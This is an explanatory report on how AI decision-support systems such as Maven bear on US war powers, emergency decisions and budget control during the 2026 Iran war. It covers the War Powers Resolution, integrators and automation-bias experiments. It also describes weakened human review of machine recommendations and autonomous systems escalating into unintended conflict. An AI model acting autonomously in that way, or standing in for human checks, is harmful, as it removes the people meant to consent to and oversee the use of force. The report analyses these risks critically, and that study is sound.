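# Military AI Advice and the Concentration of State Power: Emergency Decisions, War Powers and Budget Control

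## Who decides on war and emergencies, and where AI advice enters

The "resort to force" is a government's decision to begin using armed force. It does not include the choice of targets once fighting has begun. Usually, intelligence staff judge the threat, military planners draw up options, and a head of government chooses among them. In many democracies, a legislature must also agree and supply the money.

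Parts of this work now involve AI decision-support systems, which analyse information and give people predictions, ranked options or recommendations, while a person formally decides. The political question is whether such advice lets a president or prime minister act with the agreement of fewer people than before. Answering it requires knowing who could say no before these systems were introduced. In the United States, the main rules are in a short 1973 statute, and Congress has spent much of 2026 disputing them.

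### From threat to payment in four steps

A decision to go to war begins with an assessment of the threat. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and some governments and scholars also accept force against an imminent attack. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) sets out what a threatened government then has to work out: how likely the attack is, who is behind it, whether force is necessary, and how much force would be proportionate. Intelligence staff supply most of the answers. They cannot veto a war, but they can refuse to endorse a judgement and put their dissent on record, which makes a claim of self-defence harder to sustain. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes as jealous rivals that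 cooperate badly. This is wasteful, but it means a president can hear a second opinion.

Planners then turn a political aim into courses of action, each with its forces, timing and expected losses. They can refuse to present a plan as workable, and government lawyers can refuse to clear it as lawful. These refusals constrain a leader less than a vote does, since the leader can replace an adviser or ask a different lawyer.

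The next step is to authorise the action. The head of government can refuse by choosing none of the options. A legislature can withhold authorisation, its legal consent to a use of force or a deployment. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. In *Checks and balances on war powers*, written for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, DePetris (2021) explains that the framers also wanted the president to be free to repel sudden attacks. Judges could in principle hold an unauthorised war unlawful, but American courts avoid the subject.

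The last step is payment. The legislature can refuse the money or attach conditions to it, and budget officials can refuse to release funds that no law provides. In practice, this check comes late because Congress pays for standing forces and their weapons long before any particular crisis. A president can start a war with the forces and weapons already funded, and the legislature gains more control only when stocks run down.

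### What it means for power to concentrate

State power becomes more concentrated, as the term is used here, when an action needs the consent of fewer independent people or bodies. Suppose a strike needs a lawyer's clearance, the president's order and a vote in Congress. If the president finds a lawful way around the vote, the number drops from three to two. If the lawyer then signs whatever a planning system has rated as lawful, it drops to one, even though the paperwork still carries two signatures.

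A committee that a leader must consult but may ignore does not count towards the number, because the leader does not need its consent. The number also does not measure whether the strike is wise, since one person can decide well and a large majority can vote for a disaster. For American nuclear weapons the number is already one, because the president alone can order their use. AI advice cannot lower that number, but it can affect how much of the judgement is the president's own.

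### Authorisation, appropriation and emergency power

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law authorising force against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. By DePetris's count, the executive has invoked it at least 41 times, across 19 countries.

An appropriation is a law that permits the government to spend public money for a stated purpose. One example is the temporary funding measure that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026, which expires on 11 December. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that none of the 12 regular spending bills for the year had become law by the end of November. Legislators consent to spending and to war separately, so they can use one to constrain the other. Rainey (2026), in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, describes a draft by Democratic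 senators that would bar the use of funds for force against Iran until Congress authorises it. Executives, for their part, cite votes for money as if they were votes for war. Congress ruled out that argument in 1973 by providing that an appropriation does not authorise war unless its text expressly does so.

An emergency power is a legal power that becomes available when the executive declares or finds an emergency. The clearest military example is an attack on the United States or its armed forces. Congress has acknowledged that such an attack creates a national emergency in which the president may send troops into combat without a prior vote. Other emergency laws also make money available. In either case, much depends on who decides that an emergency exists and what information they use.

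### The War Powers Resolution

The rule on appropriations and the wording on emergencies both come from the U.S. Congress's *War Powers Resolution* (1973), which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto in the wake of the Vietnam War and has never amended. Its basic terms are these:

- The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and regularly afterwards.
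- Within 48 hours of sending them without a declaration of war, the president must report in writing to the leaders of both chambers on the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration.
- Sixty days after that report, or after the date on which it fell due, the president must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the deadline, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack.
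- The president can take up to 30 days more by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw.
- Congress can order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, a measure that both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

The 60-day period in the War Powers Resolution seems to be a window in which Congress may approve military action it has not yet approved. Some people read it as permission for the president to fight for two months. Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that this reading fits the text poorly, because the resolution gives the president no new authority. The 60-day clock depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress left undefined and administrations have since argued over.

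The last item on the list is the weakest. A later Supreme Court decision raised doubts about whether Congress can bind a president with a measure he cannot sign or veto. Congress responded by creating a faster procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a president who has begun a war without a vote in Congress may need the support of only a little over a third of one chamber to continue it.

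### Congress was losing ground before AI

DePetris lists the operations that presidents began on their own: Panama in 1989, air strikes on Iraq in 1993, 1996 and 1998, Kosovo in 1999, and strikes on Syria in 2017, 2018 and 2021. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya was too limited in scope, duration and risk to be a "war". In 2020 the Trump administration used the 2002 authorisation against Saddam Hussein's government to justify killing an Iranian general. Congress repealed that authorisation in December 2025, according to the policy reference site PolicyRisk, but the 2001 authorisation remains in force. DePetris writes as an advocate, and others would defend some of these operations as lawful. He blames Congress as much as the presidents, for avoiding politically risky votes.

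The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, has tested the statute harder. On 23 June the Senate approved a House-passed resolution against the war, the first such measure to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* reports that Trump ignored it. On 19 November the Senate rejected another resolution by 48 votes to 51. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had backed an earlier attempt, gave as his reason in CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* that the measure would not go to the president, so it was "just a statement from Congress". The executive did all this without needing AI, relying chiefly on a narrow reading of the statute and a claim that part of it is unconstitutional, both of them old tools.

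Executives also have good reasons to want to act without prior legislative approval. An attack may require a response within minutes, too soon for hundreds of legislators to deliberate. Open debate can reveal a planned operation to the enemy or expose an intelligence source. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 accommodates both concerns by allowing the president to respond to attacks on American forces and requiring consultation only where possible. The need for speed and surprise justifies starting a campaign without authorisation, but it does not explain why a war in its tenth month still has none.

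### Two routes for AI into the resort to force

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, who directs Harvard's International Security Program, have led the main academic research on what AI would change here. Their *AI and the Decision to Go to War* first set out two routes in June 2024, and their 2026 article develops them.

Decision support is the less visible route. A system estimates what an adversary will do or compares the likely results of several responses, and people consider its output when they decide. Deeks and colleagues described how a state that fears an attack could use software to estimate the chance that certain preparations, such as moving missile launchers, will lead to one. It could then compare the damage it would suffer by waiting if the attack is real with the damage it would do by striking first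 if the attack is not. Health officials routinely make such calculations, but Deeks and colleagues doubted that political and military leaders do. They thought a good system might produce more accurate and more defensible uses of force. Writing in 2018, they were unsure whether enough reliable historical data existed to train one, and they acknowledged that a state might abuse such a tool to support aggression.

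In automated self-defence, a system responds to an attack under rules that people set in advance, with no human decision at the moment of action. Militaries already had fixed defences in 2018 that were designed to stop incoming threats this way. Deeks and colleagues foresaw a wider use, in which a system that detects a cyber attack disables the attacker's computers in return. The main argument for automation is speed. A senior Department of Defense official of the Obama years warned that robots that need human permission to act would lose to enemy machines that don't. Erskine and Miller describe how uncrewed underwater or aerial vehicles from two states could react to each other until their governments are in a conflict that neither chose.

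It is documented that intelligence agencies use machine learning to collect and analyse information, and that this analysis reaches leaders indirectly. Erskine and Miller also cite reports of trials in which contractors used AI to predict attacks by adversaries, including the Taliban. They call direct influence on a decision for war "imminent and inevitable" but, in the same article, also speculative. They expect it because AI has spread through other fields of decision-making, states want to match their rivals, and technology companies now profit from military work. These are decent reasons to expect adoption but not evidence of it, and because governments deliberate on war in secret, outsiders might not see the evidence if it existed. Nuclear weapons are different, since the United States and several other powers have publicly pledged to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot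 act until a person approves.

Erskine and Miller group the expected effects under four "complications":

1. Machines displace human judgement, and because states deter one another on the assumption that people with human fears and restraint are deciding, conflicts may escalate without anyone intending it.
2. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead decision makers to use their own judgement less and eventually to lose the skill.
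3. Opaque systems may leave a state unable to explain or defend its decision for war, either to its own citizens or to other governments.
4. AI systems may alter the organisations that decide, including their chains of command, for better or for worse.

Not all of the project's researchers expect harm. In the policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI analysis could help leaders in a nuclear crisis notice that an adversary is acting out of fear, and so hold back.

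### Where each route meets a check

The two routes affect different refusals across the four steps. The entries in this table are inferences from how the procedures and systems work, not findings about any actual government decision.

| Step | Who can refuse | With AI decision support | With automated self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the threat | Intelligence staff, by dissenting | One forecast may crowd out several separate judgements, or add another to them | Preset rules classify the attack, and no analyst reviews it in time |
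| Drawing up options | Planners and lawyers | Software may rank or drop options before anyone debates them | Officials can object when they write the rules, not during the attack |
| Authorising action | Head of government, legislature, in principle courts | All keep their formal powers but may be unable to examine the advice | The first counter-attack comes before anyone can refuse it |
| Paying for it | Legislature, budget officials | A threat assessment may support a claim of emergency or defence | Forces use weapons they already have, and the bill comes later |

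When self-defence is automated, whoever approves the rules has in effect approved the response in advance. A legislature that never sees the rules has no part in that decision. This would harm Congress's role most if the first exchange of fire grew into a war, because legislators would then vote, if at all, with forces already under attack.

AI decision support does not change anyone's formal powers, and its effect depends on whether the systems are independent of one another. If the 18 American intelligence organisations each build their own, as Erskine and Miller think probable, a president may receive competing machine assessments. That is awkward in a crisis, but it preserves several sources of doubt. If the agencies came to rely on one supplier's model, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared, because they could all be repeating the same error.

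How the executive classifies a military operation can determine whether a funding limit applies to it. In December 2026 senators were close to a deal that would deny money for offensive operations against Iran but keep funding defensive ones. John Kennedy, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, called the restriction "a fiction" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), because the administration already classes everything it does against Iran as defensive. Nothing in the dispute suggests that officials needed AI to apply that label. But whether an operation counts as defensive depends on an assessment of the threat, and assessing threats is the task for which governments have the most reason to buy AI systems. An executive could cite a system's finding of imminent attack as a further argument for the label, and legislators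 might have to contest that finding without seeing the data behind it.

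## What military AI advisory systems do today

Among AI decision-support systems in military use, the public knows most about the Maven Smart System, an American platform for finding and attacking targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense launched in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, recounts that for the first demonstration, a colleague of the project's founder paid a start-up $120,000 for software that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a company that combines data from separate systems, replaced it. Maven reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official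 put the number above 100,000 in September 2026.

### From a camera to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system. It draws on official demonstrations, a journalist's book and unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system, so part of the description relies on the company's own claims.

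Suppose a drone over the Middle East films a truck carrying a missile launcher. The video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. On an analyst's screen, computer-vision software draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. The analyst confirms or corrects the label.

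The user then selects the launcher, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using their distance, fuel and the time they need. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. People still decide whether to destroy the target, although they look first at whatever the software has flagged.

CSIS does not describe the record left afterwards. Such software can log every click, so a detailed one may well exist. An investigator would want to know which options the algorithm ranked lower, which data it used, and how long the approving officer spent on the screen.

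People close to the programme report a large gain in speed. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems". By September the figure was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Few people in the 2003 cell could have stopped a strike on their own authority, but any of them might have noticed a mistake. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this.

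### What a language model adds

The detection and ranking tools each do one job. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose, can combine their outputs. An analyst might ask what has changed around an air base this week and receive a summary with suggested responses.

Sean Batir was chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, before he left government in 2025. He told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. CSIS pairs his account with a 2023 Palantir demonstration video in which an assistant proposes plans and helps carry them forward, but the video showed planned features in an invented scenario. An anonymous NGA official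 credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS cites no test to support either figure.

It is harder for software to assess intent than to identify launchers. An analyst who doubts the yellow box that software has drawn around a launcher can look at the image inside it, but someone reading a paragraph about a foreign government's intent must trace its sources or trust it. Assessments of intent also bear more directly on decisions to use force, because a government that claims self-defence against an imminent attack is making a claim about intent.

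Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the military's classified networks, and it supplied Maven's language functions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the department ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, while SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models for classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of these models, if any, would run inside Maven.

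Several models would give less independence than their number suggests, because Palantir's platform would still gather and arrange the data that each one receives.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools were cutting work that used to take hours or days down to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system. At a briefing in April, he said that his teams used AI every day and that "humans are always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

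Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave senators the same assurance: "AI is not making lethal decisions." These statements are consistent with what is publicly known about Maven, where a person orders the strike. They establish who approves a strike but not how closely that person examines the recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the worry that review becomes too cursory at such speed.

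Officials have since confirmed Maven's role, saying they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The evidence on Claude is weaker. Multiple unnamed sources told CNN that it sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). When Lyngaas wrote in May, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to the strike on an Iranian elementary school.

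The figures officials cite are weak evidence of what AI contributed. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that the system he helped to build could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and CSIS puts the first day of the war at that level. By 11 March the total was 5,500 targets, or roughly 500 a day. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes over 38 days of major combat, an average of about 355 a day. Targets and strikes are different units, so the comparison is rough, but the pace fell well below what the software could support, perhaps because few obvious targets were left. Aircraft, munitions and years of earlier intelligence work also limit how much a force can hit, and there is no version of the same campaign without AI to compare against.

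The military uses AI for more than matching weapons to targets, according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department used AI to plan strikes in Iran. Planners now ask a system what to attack and with what, he says, and then have it lay out the steps of each attack. A conventional planning group contains many specialists who check one another. Clark says software may consider the same factors, but people can hardly see how it reached its answer. He is an outside expert, and officials have not described their planning in such detail.

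### Software for whole campaigns

Hegseth had asked for more of this before the war. On 9 January, he ordered seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is meant to improve combat simulation. A third, Project Grant, concerns deterrence, which is close to the political question of when to threaten or use force, but the only outcome given in its one-sentence description is "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

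The strategy is mostly about speed:

- Commanders should have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Budget officials will review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, with a view to adjusting their resources.
- The department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what a system does and what its users want.

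The second of these affects internal checks most directly, because testing and certification requirements often come from department policy, which the board can waive without asking Congress. Defense One put it more strongly in the headline of its 2026 article, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*. Practice seems less uniform. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, still tells its staff to follow the department's 2021 responsible-AI guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The command calls the technology "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

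An order to build planning agents does not prove that they work. Thunderforge, an earlier programme with a similar aim, is meant to help the American commands for the Pacific and Europe draft plans and test them in simulated wars. The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, announced it with the company Scale AI in March 2025.

Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the Army corps that ran the exercises, makes the boldest claim about its results. He said on a podcast that Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist. He is describing his own project, but if he is even roughly right, a president could ask for five plans where staffs once had time for one. That could give the president more options, including doing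 less. A smaller staff would also leave fewer planners in a position to say that a plan will not work.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the budget, and every regional command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal year 2027. Both systems serve a larger project to build a network linking sensors and commanders across all the services. CSIS notes that this project still lacked a guiding framework when congressional auditors examined it in April 2025.

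### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that does not yet exist. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of unmanned systems, mainly drones, and does not include advising leaders.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the command's timetable. Officials are to confer with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

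Sources disagree about how much of this Congress must vote on. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise a new command of this type. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. On that reading, the Senate must still confirm the commander, and the separate budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's draft of the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, would create a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in the House appears doubtful.

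According to the memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The executive has therefore put in writing how it would proceed without new legislation, although this plan concerns a headquarters rather than a war and relies on ordinary delegation, with no AI advice involved.

### Allies buy the same platform

NATO's Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase of a version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. It planned to have the system in use within 30 days. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* reports both the purchase and the partnership.

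Neither deal settles how much the software will do by itself. Polly Scully, Palantir's defence lead in Britain, told Janes, a defence publisher, that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds.

### Integrators choose what leaders see

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call the people who make such choices integrators. They are the engineers, project managers, lawyers and interface specialists who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They work between developers, who often know little about war, and users, who often know little about software.

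During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor for the first time. Staff brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to build a working prototype. They built about 33 applications inside Maven in two weeks, and roughly half are still in use. These figures come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* repeats them and notes that no second outlet has confirmed them.

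One application summarises the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take staff four or five hours. Another picks out and summarises incoming State Department cables that are likely to affect the command's mission, for example because a country restricts overflights. Someone had to define which cables count as likely to affect the mission, and a cable warning that an ally was turning against the war might be left out if it did not mention airspace. A human assistant also leaves things out, but the commander knows the assistant and can ask what else came in. Some of this command's data now also appears on the Central Command commander's dashboard, so one team's choices can have effects beyond its own headquarters.

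The Marine Corps now uses a Maven application instead of a manual process to file situation reports, the routine reports that tell headquarters how a unit is faring. It is also encouraging each command to name someone to lead its adoption of Maven, and Hegseth's strategy required every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an "AI Integration Lead". These integrators are becoming a recognised part of the chain of command, but their position gives them no formal right to refuse anything.

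Müller and colleagues doubt that integrators will always speak up. Their users may be ministers or generals, who can overrule integrators or, if the integrators are outside consultants, dismiss them. Testing is also difficult because a system for heads of government has only a handful of users, and elections replace them. Leaders also like simplicity. When the US military tried out planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options. An integrator who simplifies the output too must decide which uncertainties to leave off the screen. Müller and colleagues base their argument on organisational research and historical cases, and have not observed integrators at work on a decision to go to war.

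### How near the advice comes to a president

The department's AI office, CDAO, describes Maven as a "tactical AI platform" for detecting objects in sensor data, but its users include the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president's principal military adviser. Central Command, where teams use AI every day, also prepares options for the White House. In his May statement to the House committee, Cooper said his command stood ready to give the president options against Iran, and he did not mention AI. One can reasonably infer that software helped shape some of the material behind such options. No official quoted above has said that it shaped the decision to begin the war.

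The other case close to a decision to use force is the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026. CSIS cites reporting that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation through an unspecified Palantir system. This does not show whether Claude played any part in the decision to launch it. None of these officials or reporters describes a system that advises on declaring an emergency.

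Secrecy explains part of the gap, and the nature of the task may explain more. A targeting system gets thousands of trials, and a drone can photograph the result of each one. Müller and colleagues point out that a country decides only once to enter a given war, usually against a new enemy, but decides many times to use force during it. Nobody can know afterwards what would have happened if the country had chosen differently. Developers therefore have little data to train a system that advises on going to war, and buyers have no good way to tell whether its advice was right.

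Leaders can also seek advice through general-purpose tools. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group on Signal, a consumer messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. Müller and colleagues use the episode to show what happens when leaders adopt a tool with no integrator present. Hegseth's strategy promises commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". An aide could ask one of them about Iran's intentions and take the answer into a meeting. None of the accounts above reports this. If it happened, outsiders would find no separate contract or budget line for it.

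## How machine advice changes a leader's decision

When an aide asks a language model about a rival's intentions and takes the answer into a meeting, the president still makes the decision, but the model can affect it in at least four ways. It selects which threats and options people see. It attaches numbers that can look more certain than they are. It produces a recommendation quickly, which leaves less time to object. And it may give leaders the answer they want to hear.

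All of this matters more if people accept machine advice without much checking. Researchers have measured how readily civilians, cadets and serving officers do so, mostly on tasks far simpler than deciding whether to go to war.

### Do people follow the machine?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from a few features whether each belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training"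 or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with how much they already knew about the technology. It was about 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginner's overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI think they understand it but don't know where it fails. Less skilled participants also followed the AI more often. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

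A minister who reads about AI and sometimes uses it is probably near the top of that hump, though this is an inference. The differences are only a few percentage points, and few participants were at the high end of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A changed answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

Military training seems to make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where one of the three researchers works. They compared them with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in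 9.0%, but those trials appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice only, the rates were about 8% and 18% after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and other differences.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

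The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated, because it seems to count people who were right from the start, and so kept their answer, as rejecting the advice. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant and the AI already agreed. The researchers also say that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

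Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Researchers there rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were strongly averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the system's reasoning reduced the aversion and led participants to weigh its recommendations more thoughtfully. These participants resemble real users more closely than any others described here, although they were judging targets rather than whether to start a war.

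Aversion to machine advice can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

Only one of these researchers asked about advice at the level where governments decide on war. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies the features of hypothetical systems to find which ones change people's answers. The conference abstract *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025) explains that he ran it in October 2023 among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI for strategic deliberation depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko had reached a similar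 result for the battlefield. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of fighting alongside AI, and that effectiveness and regulation both affected their trust. The officers in these surveys did not trust AI easily, but a survey records what people say about a system described on paper, and someone who asks for strict oversight may still miss an error when tired.

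This evidence does not suggest that soldiers obey whatever the screen shows. But a sceptical cadet can do little about errors that come from standing procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the senior officers who wrote them.

### The options that never appear

In the aircraft experiments, people always had advice to accept or reject, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what psychologists call errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. These errors are harder to catch because there is no advice to question.

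Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, describe an imaginary system for advising on the resort to force, since they know of no real one in direct use. It works like this:

1. Sensors in many places look for missile launches, weapons fire or unusual traffic on strategic routes, and AI models flag departures from the peacetime pattern.
2. Other models search intelligence, news reports, policy briefs and transcripts for anything out of the ordinary.
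3. The system combines these results into a threat analysis and shows it to the leader.
4. The same analysis goes into a further set of models, which suggest strategies for using force.

If the first models misclassify a large exercise as preparations to attack, the leader sees an alarming threat analysis alongside a set of responses designed for that threat. The two seem to support each other, but both come from the same error. The final models are also designed to suggest ways of using force, so the leader will not see an offer to negotiate among the options unless a designer included it or a human adviser raises it. Assaad and Williams assume that the leader has human advisers and is free to ignore the system.

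Human staffs leave out options too. A US Army handbook from 2023 advises commanders who are very short of time to have their staff develop a single course of action. Karina Vold of the University of Toronto thinks AI could help here. A system that takes in terrain, weather, forces and civilians could compare many plans in the time a tired staff needs to write one, and rank them for the commander. Whether software narrows or widens a leader's choice therefore depends on what it replaces. Five ranked plans are better than one hurried plan, but they may be worse than an afternoon's debate among a diplomat, a general and a lawyer about whether to use force at all.

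### An alarm that is right one time in eleven

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods, and one period in 1,000 contains a real attack. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the system.

Suppose an attack occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods. Over 100,000 periods, the system will detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet periods. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, will be real, even though the system performs exactly as its makers promised, because quiet periods vastly outnumber attacks. A leader who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" may well think an alarm means a 99% chance of attack.

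The obvious remedy is a second opinion. How much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the second check makes its own mistakes or repeats the first one's:

| What has happened | Real attacks left | False alarms left | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system raises an alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| An independent check of equal quality agrees | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A check that repeats half the system's false alarms agrees | 98 | about 500 | 16% |
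| A reviewer who sees only the system's output agrees | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The independent check might be a radar used to confirm a satellite's detection. This takes time, and requiring both to agree means missing two attacks in 100 instead of one. The reviewer in the last row has no way to tell the 99 real alarms from the 999 false ones, so the reviewer's agreement adds almost no evidence of an attack. The record would still show that both a machine and an official had confirmed it.

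Attacks are more likely in a crisis. If an attack came in one period out of 50, the same alarm would be right about 67% of the time. No government can measure the chance that a particular rival will attack in a particular week, so someone has to estimate it. Leaders will find the alarm persuasive if they are already convinced that war is coming, and will otherwise want more evidence.

Assaad and Williams base part of their imaginary system on a real case of this kind. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

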